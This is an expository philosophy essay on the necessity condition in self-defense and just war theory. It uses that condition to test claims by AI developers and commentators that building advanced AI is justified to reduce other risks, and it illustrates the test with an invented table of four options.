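# The necessity condition in the ethics of self-defense and war, and what it demands of claims that advanced AI is needed to reduce risk

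## Justified defense and the claim that advanced AI is needed

The necessity condition in the ethics of self-defense and war requires that a person who harms someone to avert a threat, or a state that goes to war to avert one, have no better way to do so, considering both the harm done and the protection gained. Some of the people building advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at or above human level, now argue in similar terms that the technology is dangerous but the world needs it to reduce other dangers. Philosophers developed the theory of defense for cases involving murderers, armies and runaway trolleys, so anything it implies about AI is an inference from the theory.

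Suppose a woman is about to kill a man because she envies his success. He can save himself by shooting her dead or by breaking her leg, and either would certainly stop her. Four conditions bear on what he may do:

- The threat must be unjustified. If she were only defending herself against his own murderous attack, he would have no right to shoot back.
- There must be some reason to favour him over her, since otherwise one life simply stands against another.
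- The harm must be proportionate to what it prevents. Killing a would-be murderer to save her victim passes this test.
- The harm must be necessary. Here shooting fails, because a broken leg would protect him just as well.

So shooting her is proportionate and still wrong.

The usual reason for favouring the defender is that the attacker is liable. A person is liable to a harm when, through her own conduct, she has lost the right not to have it inflicted on her to avert a threat. Under a liability justification, the attacker therefore cannot complain about her broken leg, claim compensation for it or fight back. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), some require blame, some require only moral responsibility for the threat, and others think that causing the threat is enough. A much-discussed test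 case is a careful driver who loses control of a well-kept car and is about to hit a pedestrian. She has done nothing blameworthy, but on the responsibility view she is still liable, because she chose to do something she knew could endanger others and it is fairer for her to bear the resulting harm than for the pedestrian to bear it.

A lesser-evil justification does not require the person harmed to be liable. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an engineer diverts it to a side track, where it kills one workman. The workman has done nothing wrong and keeps his right not to be killed, but the engineer overrides that right because so much more is at stake on the main track. Since the workman still has that right, the harm averted has to be substantially greater than the harm done. Many people also think that someone harmed in this way deserves compensation.

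Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive in relation to the harm averted. If someone can stop a slap only by killing the attacker, they must put up with the slap. How much harm is excessive depends on who suffers it. Following Jeff McMahan, philosophers use "narrow proportionality" for the limit on harm to people who are liable to it, and "wide proportionality" for the limit on harm to people who are not. Someone who throws a grenade at an attacker may permissibly injure the attacker more severely than the attacker was going to injure him. If the blast also hits a passer-by, the good achieved has to exceed the passer-by's injury by a considerable margin.

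Just war theory applies similar conditions to states. Seth Lazar's *War*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists six for the decision to fight: a just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. Last resort is another name for the necessity condition. Lazar explains that one judges proportionality by comparing force with letting the threat run its course, and necessity by comparing force with every other option that might avert or reduce the threat.

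### The argument for building advanced AI

Put as an argument, the claim about AI runs like this:

1. Other dangers threaten many people.
2. Advanced AI would reduce those dangers.
3. The risk that advanced AI itself brings is smaller than the reduction.
4. So building advanced AI is justified.

The third premise is about proportionality. It compares the risk AI would add with the risk it would remove, with doing nothing as the only alternative. Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10% without advanced AI. Building it quickly would cut that to 4% but add 3% of its own, for a total of roughly 7%. Now suppose a slower, more careful programme would cut the other dangers only to 5% but add just 1%. The three premises are still true, but building quickly is now the worse choice, at 7% against 6%. The argument doesn't show this because it leaves out the slower programme. Similarly,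 a defender who shoots his attacker may truthfully say that he would otherwise have died, but that doesn't settle whether he could have stopped her by shooting her in the leg instead.

The conclusion therefore requires a further premise, that no available course of action does better than building advanced AI in the way proposed. Proponents sometimes say things that bear on this premise, and how much they say depends on which dangers they have in mind.

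### Three versions

The catastrophe version of the claim concerns dangers unrelated to AI, such as climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, stated it plainly in an interview with Billy Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way, and he compared it to the cavalry. He also said that the benefits of the technology must "substantially outweigh" the risk of harm, which is close to the standard for a lesser-evil justification. On climate, he considered the alternative of collective action, but doubted that people would act together quickly enough to make a meaningful difference. He saw no solution other than more technology, "including AI assisted technologies". This is a real claim of necessity,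 though a brief one. But it concerns technology in general, and new batteries or energy sources might not require general AI.

The rival-AI version concerns AI that other people build. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and that well-made AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

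For an AI developer, doing nothing means leaving others to build advanced AI, and how bad that looks depends on a forecast of what rivals would do. The developer's own conduct affects that forecast. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls that OpenAI was founded by people who distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI by people who distrusted OpenAI. The founders saw each new company as a safeguard against the others, but each also added another competitor to the race.

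Amodei's position is more developed than the four-line argument. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds, and says the question was always how to build it as well as whether to. He considers a halt or a pause, dismisses both as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes slowing down. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called building AI too fast "reckless". So he compares at least three courses of action, and a critic has to address his reasons for ranking them as he does.

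In the mortality version, the danger is ordinary death. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, by which he means AI well beyond human level, might cure most of what kills them. He compares developing it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. On this view, a very high risk can be worth taking. In his simplest model, where the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, people alive today gain life expectancy as long as the chance of annihilation is below about 97%. His later models add the option of waiting.

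An alternative to advanced AI may address the danger in one version of the claim but not in another. A treaty that reliably stopped everyone from building advanced AI would remove the danger from rival AI but would not help heart patients. A vaccine programme might do a good deal to reduce the risk of pandemics without affecting authoritarian governments. Anyone who doesn't keep the versions separate can respond to an objection to one by switching to another.

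### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The "Faust parameter" recurs in discussions of how much risk AI is worth. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

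Aaronson's reason for the figure was curiosity, which he named, along with wonder, as a central part of why he wanted such systems to exist. He wanted to know whether a future model could find the true quantum theory of gravity or explain consciousness. Häggström instead reports Aaronson's reason as the hope that AI will save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. That would make the Faust parameter a case of the catastrophe version, but Aaronson did not define it that way. Elsewhere in the same post, Aaronson did ask whether AI could help with other crises of civilization, and he answered that he did not know but wanted to see it tried.

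The difference matters because knowledge, however valuable, is not protection from a threat. Someone who would risk everyone's life for the theory of quantum gravity is not defending anybody. Also, a Faust parameter is the greatest risk a person would accept for some good, whereas the necessity condition concerns whether the same good could be obtained with less risk.

About two weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson came much closer to the argument from other dangers. He explained that some readers had mistaken the 2% risk he would tolerate for an estimate of the actual risk. He then gave an estimate, also 2%, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and concluded in favour of going ahead "with extreme caution". He added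 that even before AI, he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much higher than 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change or ecological collapse.

Aaronson presented his estimate as rough. In *On being wrong about AI* he explained, tongue in cheek, that he had taken the geometric mean of the probability his most worried friends would consider sane, about 50%, and the one everyone else would, about 0.1%, which gives about 2%. More recently, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he admitted that he had not seen as far ahead as others had, and said that the least he could do was update his views.

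### Where the analogy with defense is weak

The catastrophe and mortality versions of the claim often involve no attacker. Heart disease is not an attacker, and neither is a warming climate, even if the people who burn the fuel bear some responsibility for it. Since there is usually nobody whose liability could justify the harm, builders of AI have to rely on a lesser-evil justification, which makes their task harder. The necessity condition still applies, because it doesn't depend on there being an attacker. If the engineer could have sent the trolley down an empty track, killing the workman would have been plainly wrong.

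The rival-AI version does involve something like attackers, such as a government that means to use AI to dominate other countries. But an AI that escaped its makers' control would harm others besides that government. The case resembles the grenade example, with nearly all of humanity in the passer-by's position.

Most people whom advanced AI puts at risk are bystanders, meaning they are not responsible for the threat it is supposed to avert. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 2% chance of it would amount to 160 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The argument's third premise is too weak to justify harm to bystanders. It is only that AI's risk is smaller than the reduction it brings, and a lesser-evil justification requires the reduction to be substantially larger. Aaronson's estimates, roughly 2% for ruin and 2% or a little more for rescue, would not obviously meet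 that requirement.

The developers present themselves as defenders, but like the careful driver, they knowingly do something that could kill uninvolved people. If their AI went wrong, they could be liable under the responsibility view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as an aim, which counts in the developers' favour because they do not intend the harm. Many also think causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This counts against the developers, because they would be killing people if their AI caused deaths, whereas by not building it they would be allowing people to die of existing diseases.

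The comparison with defense arguably makes the case for AI look weaker than it is, because the people put at risk may also benefit. The workman gains nothing from his own death, but a person endangered by advanced AI might also be cured of cancer or protected from a pandemic by it. A risk imposed on someone partly for her own good is easier to defend than one imposed purely for the good of others, which is why Bostrom uses the analogy of surgery. But patients choose their operations, and a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even when the odds are good. Häggström makes the point with a taxi driver who proposes to jump a rising bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would benefit too, yet the driver asks them first, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people affected by what his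 company releases. Häggström accepts that giving every individual a veto would halt technological progress. He wants collective consent instead, through elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it.

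## Necessity as a comparison among options

The four-line argument for building advanced AI lacks a premise about alternatives. Theorists of defense have worked out in some detail what such a premise would have to establish, though they came to the question late. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Seth Lazar (2012) observed that philosophers had written a great deal about the other three conditions of justified defense but had generally neglected necessity. He starts with the ordinary meaning of "necessary", revises it in response to a series of counterexamples, and arrives at a test that compares options in pairs.

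### Whose harm counts

In ordinary English, something is necessary to avert an outcome if nobody can avert the outcome without it. For example, a football team has to score at least as many goals as its opponents to avoid defeat. In this sense, a defensive harm would be necessary if the defender could not avert the threat without inflicting that harm.

Harm comes in degrees, and a defender who can save himself by breaking his attacker's leg has no need to shoot her dead. Philosophers and lawyers therefore usually define a harm as necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by inflicting less harm on the attacker. Nobody disputes the result in the simplest cases. In *Distributive Justice for Aggressors* (2020), Patrick Tomlin describes a defender who can stop an attacker with either 20 units of harm or 10, so the extra 10 units would be gratuitous.

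Lazar's first objection is that this definition counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can shoot her in the arm or the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for her and protect him equally well, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander. He should obviously aim at the arm. Lazar argues that proportionality doesn't fully explain why. If the defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself, the risk to one bystander may well be proportionate, but it is still unnecessary because a shot at the arm would save the same ten people.

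Adding up everyone's injuries equally doesn't work either. If the arm wound were the more serious one, it could outweigh the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined, and the defender would have to aim at the leg even though this injures the bystander. Lazar therefore measures morally weighted harm, in which an attacker's injuries count for less than a bystander's. Jeff McMahan, working independently, gives a simpler case in *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016). A victim can stop a would-be killer by breaking his arm, or by a method that leaves him unhurt but breaks a bystander's finger. She should break the arm, even though it is the greater injury, because the attacker is liable to be harmed and the bystander is not.

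To account for luck, Lazar compares risks of harm instead of actual harm. Suppose a defender shoots his attacker in the leg, severs an artery and kills her, when by chance a bullet in the head would have left her alive. Another defender throws a grenade at an attacker standing next to a bystander, when he could have used a gun, and nobody dies. Judged by actual harm, the leg shot was unnecessary and the grenade was the right choice, but comparing risks corrects both verdicts. Risk alone doesn't help a defender who kills because he has no way of knowing about a hidden button that would have protected him, so Lazar also makes the judgment depend on the defender's evidence. On the resulting definition, a harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence could not avert the threat by risking a smaller amount of morally weighted harm.

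### Different chances of success

All of these definitions treat the options as equally good at stopping the attack, which Lazar considers an important and widespread mistake. Suppose the defender can either shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her, with a 0.5 chance of saving it, and break one of her ribs. Both methods could avert the threat and disarming risks less harm, so the latest definition requires him to disarm her, even if the chance of success were only 0.1. The definition gives no weight to the defender's interests as long as the gentler method has some chance of working.

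One response is to compare harms only among options whose chance of success meets some threshold. Any particular threshold would be arbitrary, so Lazar tries using proportionality to set it. The defender may first seek the best chance of survival he can get by proportionate means. Necessity then requires only that he choose the least harmful option that offers a chance that good. In the example he may shoot, since killing a would-be murderer for a 0.9 chance of survival is probably proportionate and no less harmful option offers as good a chance.

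Now suppose the defender has a 0.85 chance of surviving if he disarms her, which would break her rib. Killing her gives him a 0.9 chance, so he may still kill her, even though this raises his chance of survival by only 0.05. Lazar accepts that an attacker's interests count for less than her victim's, but finds it implausible that they count for so little.

Adding a bystander makes the problem worse. Suppose the attacker threatens two people, and will use a bystander as a human shield if the defender shoots. With two lives at stake, the risk to the bystander may be proportionate. If so, any advantage in effectiveness, however slight, makes shooting necessary. Yet it seems the defender should accept some extra risk himself to spare the bystander.

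International law has a looser standard. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, forces choosing between military targets that offer a similar advantage must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. If "similar" replaces "equal or better" in the definition, a chance of 0.85 may be close enough to 0.9 to rule out the killing. But someone then has to decide how close counts as similar, and Lazar points out that wherever they draw the line, the same kind of counterexample will arise near it.

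He concludes that neither a threshold nor a strict order of priority works, and that defenders have to weigh the risks they impose against the risks they avert. On his final definition, a harm is necessary if and only if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with each less harmful alternative, the further reduction in risk to the people under threat justifies the further risk of morally weighted harm.

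In the original case, the defender has to consider whether an additional 0.4 chance of survival justifies killing someone when he could break her rib instead. If disarming her were just as effective but would break his arm, he would have to consider whether saving his arm justifies killing her. The definition gives no rule for weighing his safety against the harm to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar choice, between killing an attacker with a 0.9 chance of success and breaking her arm. If breaking her arm has a 0.1 chance of success, killing her seems necessary, but at 0.7 perhaps it is not, which leaves a good deal of room for disagreement about the chances in between.

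### Lazar's test in numbers

Lazar illustrates the test by reducing each option to a pair of numbers, the morally weighted risk of harm inflicted and the morally weighted risk of harm averted. Suppose a defender must choose between [10, 10] and [11, 10]. The second option inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more, so it is unnecessary by anyone's standard. If the choice is instead between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option averts four more units of harm but inflicts five more, so it is also unnecessary.

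In general, if the more harmful option is [h₁, a₁] and the less harmful one is [h₂, a₂], the more harmful one passes when

h₁ − h₂ ≤ a₁ − a₂.

Rearranging gives a₁ − h₁ ≥ a₂ − h₂. So when a single scale can measure all the harms, an option meets the necessity condition if its net benefit is at least as great as that of every less harmful option.

Lazar describes the rejected options as involving superfluous harm, and he argues that his test is therefore closer to the ordinary idea of necessity than it looks. This is a little strained. Giving up [11, 10] for [10, 10] avoids a unit of harm without losing any protection. But a defender who gives up [15, 14] for [10, 10] loses four units of protection, and he cannot remove only the one unit of harm that Lazar calls superfluous. The test weighs harm against protection, and cases of pure waste are only the easiest ones it covers.

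Both rejected options are also worse than inaction, [0, 0], because each inflicts more harm than it averts. But the test can also exclude options that are much better than inaction. If each defensive option provided ten more units of protection, [15, 24] would have a net benefit of 9, but it would still fail the test because [10, 20] would have a net benefit of 10.

More than one option can pass the necessity test. In Lazar's example, a defender facing a murderous attacker can shoot her dead, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting is the most likely to succeed, while beheading and disarming have equal, lower chances. Beheading fails the test because it does far more harm than disarming and is no more likely to succeed. Disarming passes because the chance of saving the defender's life justifies breaking the attacker's arm. Shooting also passes,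 assuming its better chance of success justifies the extra harm. The defender may therefore shoot her, or disarm her and accept the greater risk to himself if he is reluctant to kill. Inaction harms nobody, so the test doesn't apply to it.

The test permits this choice because it compares each option only with less harmful ones. An option doesn't fail the test just because a more harmful one would protect people better.

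### The traditional and trade-off interpretations

McMahan contrasts two interpretations of necessity. On the traditional interpretation, a defender must choose the least harmful option among those with the highest chance of success. On the trade-off interpretation, he must choose the option with the morally best balance between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes, taking into account its chance of success.

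The traditional interpretation gives the wrong answer when the most effective option kills a bystander. Suppose a victim can either kill two culpable attackers, which has a 99% chance of saving her life, or disable them harmlessly, which is certain to save her but kills a bystander. She clearly may not kill a bystander to improve her chances by one percentage point. A defender of the traditional interpretation can reply that proportionality already forbids killing the bystander, whose death is about as bad as her own. McMahan therefore offers another case, Counterexample 3, in which that reply is not available.

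Ten culpable attackers are about to kill 100 innocent people. Someone else can intervene in either of two ways:

- She can kill all ten attackers, with a 99% chance of saving all 100 people.
- She can kill one attacker in a way that is certain to save all 100 people, but that also kills two bystanders as a side effect.

Suppose a rescuer can save 100 people either by killing ten attackers, with a 1% chance of failure, or by a method that is certain to work but kills two bystanders as a side effect. Both options seem proportionate. The attackers are liable to be killed, and it is reasonable to think that saving 100 people can justify two bystander deaths. The traditional interpretation selects the second option because it is certain to work. That option also causes fewer deaths. McMahan calls this result perverse and thinks the rescuer must kill the attackers and accept the chance of failure.

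Killing the ten attackers carries a 1% chance of losing 100 innocent people, or one expected innocent death, while the alternative kills two bystanders for certain. Killing the attackers is therefore better for innocent people as a group, even without any special protection for bystanders. But if every death counted equally, it would be much worse, with 11 expected deaths against three. His verdict therefore requires the attackers' deaths to count for very little.

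On the trade-off interpretation, a better chance of success can justify more harm. In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) imagines soldiers who can either save 100 civilians for certain in a way that kills one bystander, or use a method that harms no bystander but has only an 80% chance of saving the civilians. The second method would mean 20 expected civilian deaths. McMahan thinks the bystander's death is not unnecessary, because it is unavoidable if the soldiers are to have the much better chance of success.

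McMahan suspects that the word "necessary" has misled people into assuming that the condition must permit whatever is necessary for a just aim. They also treat a means as necessary if it is more likely than any other to achieve the aim. On that reasoning, the most effective option always meets the condition. A defender may then use it whenever it is proportionate, even if an option with a slightly lower chance of success would cause much less harm.

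Thomas Hurka's earlier account of war, in *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), has much the same structure as the trade-off interpretation. He notes that last resort would be easy to apply if diplomacy could achieve everything that war could, because the two would differ only in how much they destroy. Usually diplomacy can't, and if it fails, it may have given an aggressor time to arm, which makes the eventual war bloodier. Hurka therefore subtracts each option's relevant harms from its relevant benefits, and counts war as a last resort only when it has a better balance than every alternative.

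Hurka and McMahan require the best option, whereas Lazar may permit several. This difference matters less when someone proposes the most harmful option available. Every other option is then less harmful, so Lazar's test compares the proposal with all of them. When the harms can be measured on one scale, the proposal passes only if no alternative has a greater net benefit.

### Finding the best option

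McMahan suggests finding the morally best option by turning each question of necessity into one of proportionality. Suppose a victim can either kill a would-be murderer and escape unhurt, or disable him harmlessly but suffer a painful bruise from his attack. McMahan sets aside the option of letting herself be killed, which nobody would require of her. He then treats disabling the attacker, the less harmful option, as the default, meaning what will happen unless she does something else. Compared with that default, killing him would only spare her a bruise. Killing even a would-be murderer to prevent a bruise is disproportionate, so killing him is unnecessary.

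The answer may change if the attacker, once disabled, could still break both the victim's legs. If killing him to save her legs would be proportionate, it is necessary. She may still choose to spare him and suffer the broken legs. McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her would not be free to make that choice for her, though he leaves the question open.

When there are three or more options, the defender takes the least harmful one as the default and compares the others with it one at a time. He discards any option that is disproportionate as an alternative to the default. If an option is better than the default, it becomes the new default. This process leaves the best option, or several that are equally good.

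McMahan himself raises what he calls a powerful objection. The method assumes "better than" is transitive, so that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X must be better than Z. But some considerations may matter when comparing X with Z and not when comparing either with Y. Z could then be better than X, even though the defender has already discarded Z for being worse than Y.

McMahan takes this problem from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In a summary of his book *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) describes two questions he has put to audiences around the world. He asks whether it would be better to suffer a certain pain, or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone prefers the shorter pain. He then asks them to compare two very long lives. One has 15 mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of excruciating torture, and the other has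 16 bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone prefers the life with the extra monthly bite, however long the lives are.

These answers conflict if "better than" is transitive. One can make the torture slightly milder and much longer, again and again, until it is no worse at any moment than an occasional mosquito bite. The first answer implies that each step makes things worse. Transitivity then implies that two years of torture are better than one extra bite a month, which almost everyone denies. Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails. He now thinks only that people cannot keep all three beliefs, and that it is very hard to decide which to give up.

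Temkin also explains why this matters for choosing in stages. Someone deciding among seven cars may compare two, discard the worse one, compare the better one with a third, and so on, making six comparisons. Discarding a car is safe only if no later comparison could give a reason to choose it after all.

In a defensive case, the result could depend on the order in which the defender compares his options. Suppose X is the least harmful option, Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z. If he compares X with Y first, he will switch to Y and then to Z. If he compares X with Z first, he will keep X and then switch to Y. Whichever option he ends up with, he will have discarded a better one.

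McMahan replies that the problem is general and may be no worse for his method than for any other way of finding the best option. If some method avoids it, he thinks that method is likely to be preferable. This seems a fair reply, and he gives no example of a defensive choice whose options actually form a circle. Lazar's test doesn't depend on order, since it compares every pair of options and discards none along the way. But if the options did form a circle, his test couldn't identify a best one either, because each would be worse than some other.

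### Which alternatives belong in the comparison

The result of any such test depends on which options are compared. The defender must at least be able to take them. A skilled karate chop might knock an attacker out harmlessly, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that doesn't make other force unnecessary for someone who has never learned karate.

Philosophers disagree about whether the alternatives must also serve the same end. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, holds that they must, so the chance to do some unrelated good does not make an act of defense unnecessary. But he adds that soldiers should compare destroying one military target with destroying another, because although these are in a sense different ends, both are means of winning the war.

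Kieran Oberman argues in *Killing and Rescuing* (2020) that a killing can sometimes be unnecessary because the agent could instead rescue different people from a different threat. On the standard view, only an alternative that rescues the same people from the same threat can make a killing unnecessary. A trolley case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports Oberman. Two trolleys are each heading for a different group of five people, and a bystander has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while diverting the second would send it down an empty track. Diverting the first seems wrong, because the bystander could save just as many people without killing anyone.

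On the narrower view, whether AI is necessary depends on how we describe the end. A vaccine programme and a general AI system are both means of preventing human extinction from any cause, but the vaccine programme is not a means of curing ageing. A developer could make almost any project look necessary by describing its end so specifically that nothing else would achieve it.

### An invented example with four options

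Applying these tests to AI is a reasonable inference. Builders of AI mostly need lesser-evil justifications, and Tomlin points out that necessity limits these as well as liability justifications.

Suppose a government wants to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and has four options. It can do without advanced AI. It can invest in narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures. It can build general AI, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, after a delay spent on making it safer. Or it can build general AI now. The table gives invented figures in percentage points of catastrophe risk. For simplicity, it treats risks as additive, so one can subtract the risk AI adds from the other risks it removes.

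| Option | Risk added by AI | Other risk removed | Net reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. No advanced AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B. Narrow AI | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| C. General AI after a delay | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D. General AI now | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If a point of added risk counts the same as a point of removed risk, option D beats option A, since it adds 6 points and removes 8. Its supporters can truthfully say that the world would be safer with general AI now than with no advanced AI. But compared with C, D adds 3 more points of risk and removes only 2 more, so it fails Lazar's test. It also fails against B, because it adds 5.5 more points and removes only 5 more.

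Options B and C both pass. Compared with A, B adds half a point of risk and removes 3, for a net reduction of 2.5 points. C adds 3 points and removes 6, for a net reduction of 3. Compared with B, C adds 2.5 more points and removes 3 more. Only C qualifies under the trade-off interpretation, because it has the greatest net reduction.

An option can therefore be better than doing nothing without being necessary. D is better than doing nothing but worse than the government's other two options. Bostrom's now-or-never model compares only the equivalents of A and D, while his later models come closer to what the necessity condition requires.

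The traditional interpretation instead selects D, if D is proportionate, because D removes more of the other risk than any alternative. Someone who argues that general AI is necessary because nothing else would reduce the other dangers as much relies on this interpretation, perhaps without realising it. Counterexample 3 is a reason to reject the argument, since there too the most effective option does more harm to innocent people than its extra effectiveness is worth.

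Whether B is permissible may also depend on who is choosing. Lazar lets a defender pick a gentler and less effective option, which makes sense when the defender is risking his own life. A government, however, would be choosing for everyone exposed to the remaining dangers. If McMahan is right to suspect that third parties have less freedom than victims to accept a worse outcome, the government may have to choose C.

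Supporters of D could say that delay is not available, perhaps because rivals would go ahead anyway. But on these figures D also loses to B, so they would have to rule out narrow AI too, or else dispute the figures. If D removed 9 points of other risk instead of 8, it would tie with C and pass Lazar's test. Giving more weight to the risk that AI adds, because bystanders bear most of it, would put D further behind.

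## Harming attackers and harming bystanders

The table of four options weighted each point of risk that AI adds the same as each point it removes. Equal weighting is hard to reconcile with the theory of defense when the added risk falls on bystanders, because injuring a bystander requires more justification than injuring an attacker. The size of that difference can change which options pass the necessity test.

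### Why liability changes the weight of a harm

A broken arm hurts an attacker as much as anyone else, but he has lost the right not to have his arm broken when that would stop him. A bystander has not lost that right, so McMahan requires a victim to break a would-be killer's arm rather than a bystander's finger. A victim's own injuries also count in full. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can save himself from a murderer by pushing him off a ledge, which would break the murderer's leg, or by jumping off it, which would break his own arm. He may push the murderer even if a broken leg is the worse injury.

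Harm to an attacker still matters morally. In a case that McMahan calls Kill or Bruise, a highly culpable attacker will kill a woman unless she either kills him or disables him harmlessly in a way that gives a bystander a painful bruise. It seems clear that she should bruise the bystander. This is a problem for the view that a liability justification always takes priority over a lesser-evil justification. The attacker seems to be liable to death, whereas only a lesser-evil justification could justify the bruise, so that view would require her to kill the attacker rather than bruise the bystander.

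A lesser-evil justification also requires the harm averted to be substantially greater than the harm done. McMahan estimates how much greater by using the trolley problem, in which an engineer diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one. He presumes that philosophers have kept the number at five because it is the lowest that most people would accept as enough to justify killing one. Many people also think it matters that the engineer redirects an existing threat. They would want more than five saved if the only way to save them were to blow up the trolley with a bomb that would also kill a bystander. Soldiers who kill civilians as a side effect usually create a new threat, so McMahan infers that many people's intuitions commit them to a ratio of at least six to one in war. He expects many to find this too restrictive.

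These ratios affect necessity as well as proportionality. McMahan's method turns each comparison of options into a question of proportionality, so if the extra harm falls on bystanders, the extra protection has to be substantially greater. In the earlier rescue example, the rescuer must choose between killing ten attackers and using a slightly surer method that kills two bystanders. The surer method saves one more innocent life on average, but at a ratio of five to one it would have to save ten more. The soldiers can raise the chance of saving 100 civilians from 80% to 100%, but one bystander would die. This saves 20 more civilians on average, well over the five required. A ratio of five to one gives McMahan's verdict in both cases, although he does not derive the verdicts from it.

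### "Narrow" and "wide" necessity

McMahan uses "narrow" and "wide" for proportionality. Applied to necessity, the same words could mark either of two distinctions.

A necessity test can be narrow or wide in two senses. In the first, a narrow test would count only harm to the attacker, and a wide one would count harm to everybody. In the second, a narrow test would compare only options at least as likely to succeed as the one being judged, while a wide one would let a defender accept a somewhat lower chance of success in order to do less harm.

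A test can be wide in one sense and narrow in the other. For example, the traditional interpretation can count harm to bystanders, but it ignores that harm whenever the more harmful option is even slightly more likely to succeed. The trade-off interpretation and Lazar's final test are wide in both senses.

Someone who says that general AI passes a "narrow" necessity test might mean that nothing else would be as effective, or that the test leaves bystanders out. Neither would be much of a defence of building it, and the claim would be clearer if they said which they meant.

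### Whether anyone can be liable to unnecessary harm

McMahan thinks the conflict in Kill or Bruise may be only apparent. If bruising the bystander is the better option, killing the attacker is unnecessary, and perhaps nobody can be liable to an unnecessary harm. In that case, the defender never had a liability justification for killing the attacker. Internalism is the view that necessity is part of liability in this way. Externalists hold that an attacker's conduct determines what he is liable to, and that necessity separately limits what a defender may do.

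Internalists and externalists agree that unnecessary harm is wrong but disagree about whether it wrongs the attacker. Suppose a man is about to murder a woman who could walk away in complete safety and call the police, but she stands her ground and kills him. Internalists believe she violated his rights, while externalists believe she acted wrongly but gave him no grounds for complaint.

McMahan defends internalism by contrasting liability with desert. If people can deserve to suffer, there may be a reason to harm them even when doing so protects nobody. He argues that liability is about the just distribution of harm that someone has to bear, so when nobody has to bear any, there is nothing to distribute. In his example, a man rushes at a woman with a meat cleaver. She has one bullet and could stop him by shooting him in one leg, but she waits until his legs are in line and shoots him through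 both. If she had used two bullets, firing the second after the first had stopped him, she would plainly have wronged him. McMahan sees no morally significant difference between the two cases.

The philosopher Helen Frowe is an externalist, but she still limits the harm to which an attacker is liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that the harm must be proportionate and a means of averting the threat, though it need not be the least harmful means. Suppose a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a parachute. The gunman is liable to be killed because killing him would stop him, even though the victim could escape by jumping. A poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose, with no antidote, is not liable to be harmed, because harming her would not save the victim.

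Externalism explains why a murderer may not fight back against a victim who uses too much force, but it is less plausible for attackers who are not to blame. Suppose a homeowner reasonably mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer and takes aim at him. If the visitor could save himself by stepping aside but kills the homeowner instead, she surely has a complaint against him, and her family might reasonably expect compensation. Frowe's view implies that she has no such complaint.

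Internalists have the opposite problem, since they seem to give even a would-be murderer full rights against his victim. McMahan replies that the attacker's greater responsibility limits those rights. If the woman who could have walked away is about to shoot, the attacker may injure her hand by knocking the gun from it, but only if this also leaves him unable to threaten her. He may not kill her. If she harms him unnecessarily, she owes him some compensation, but he should bear most of the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this reply because her choice to stand and fight made harm unavoidable.

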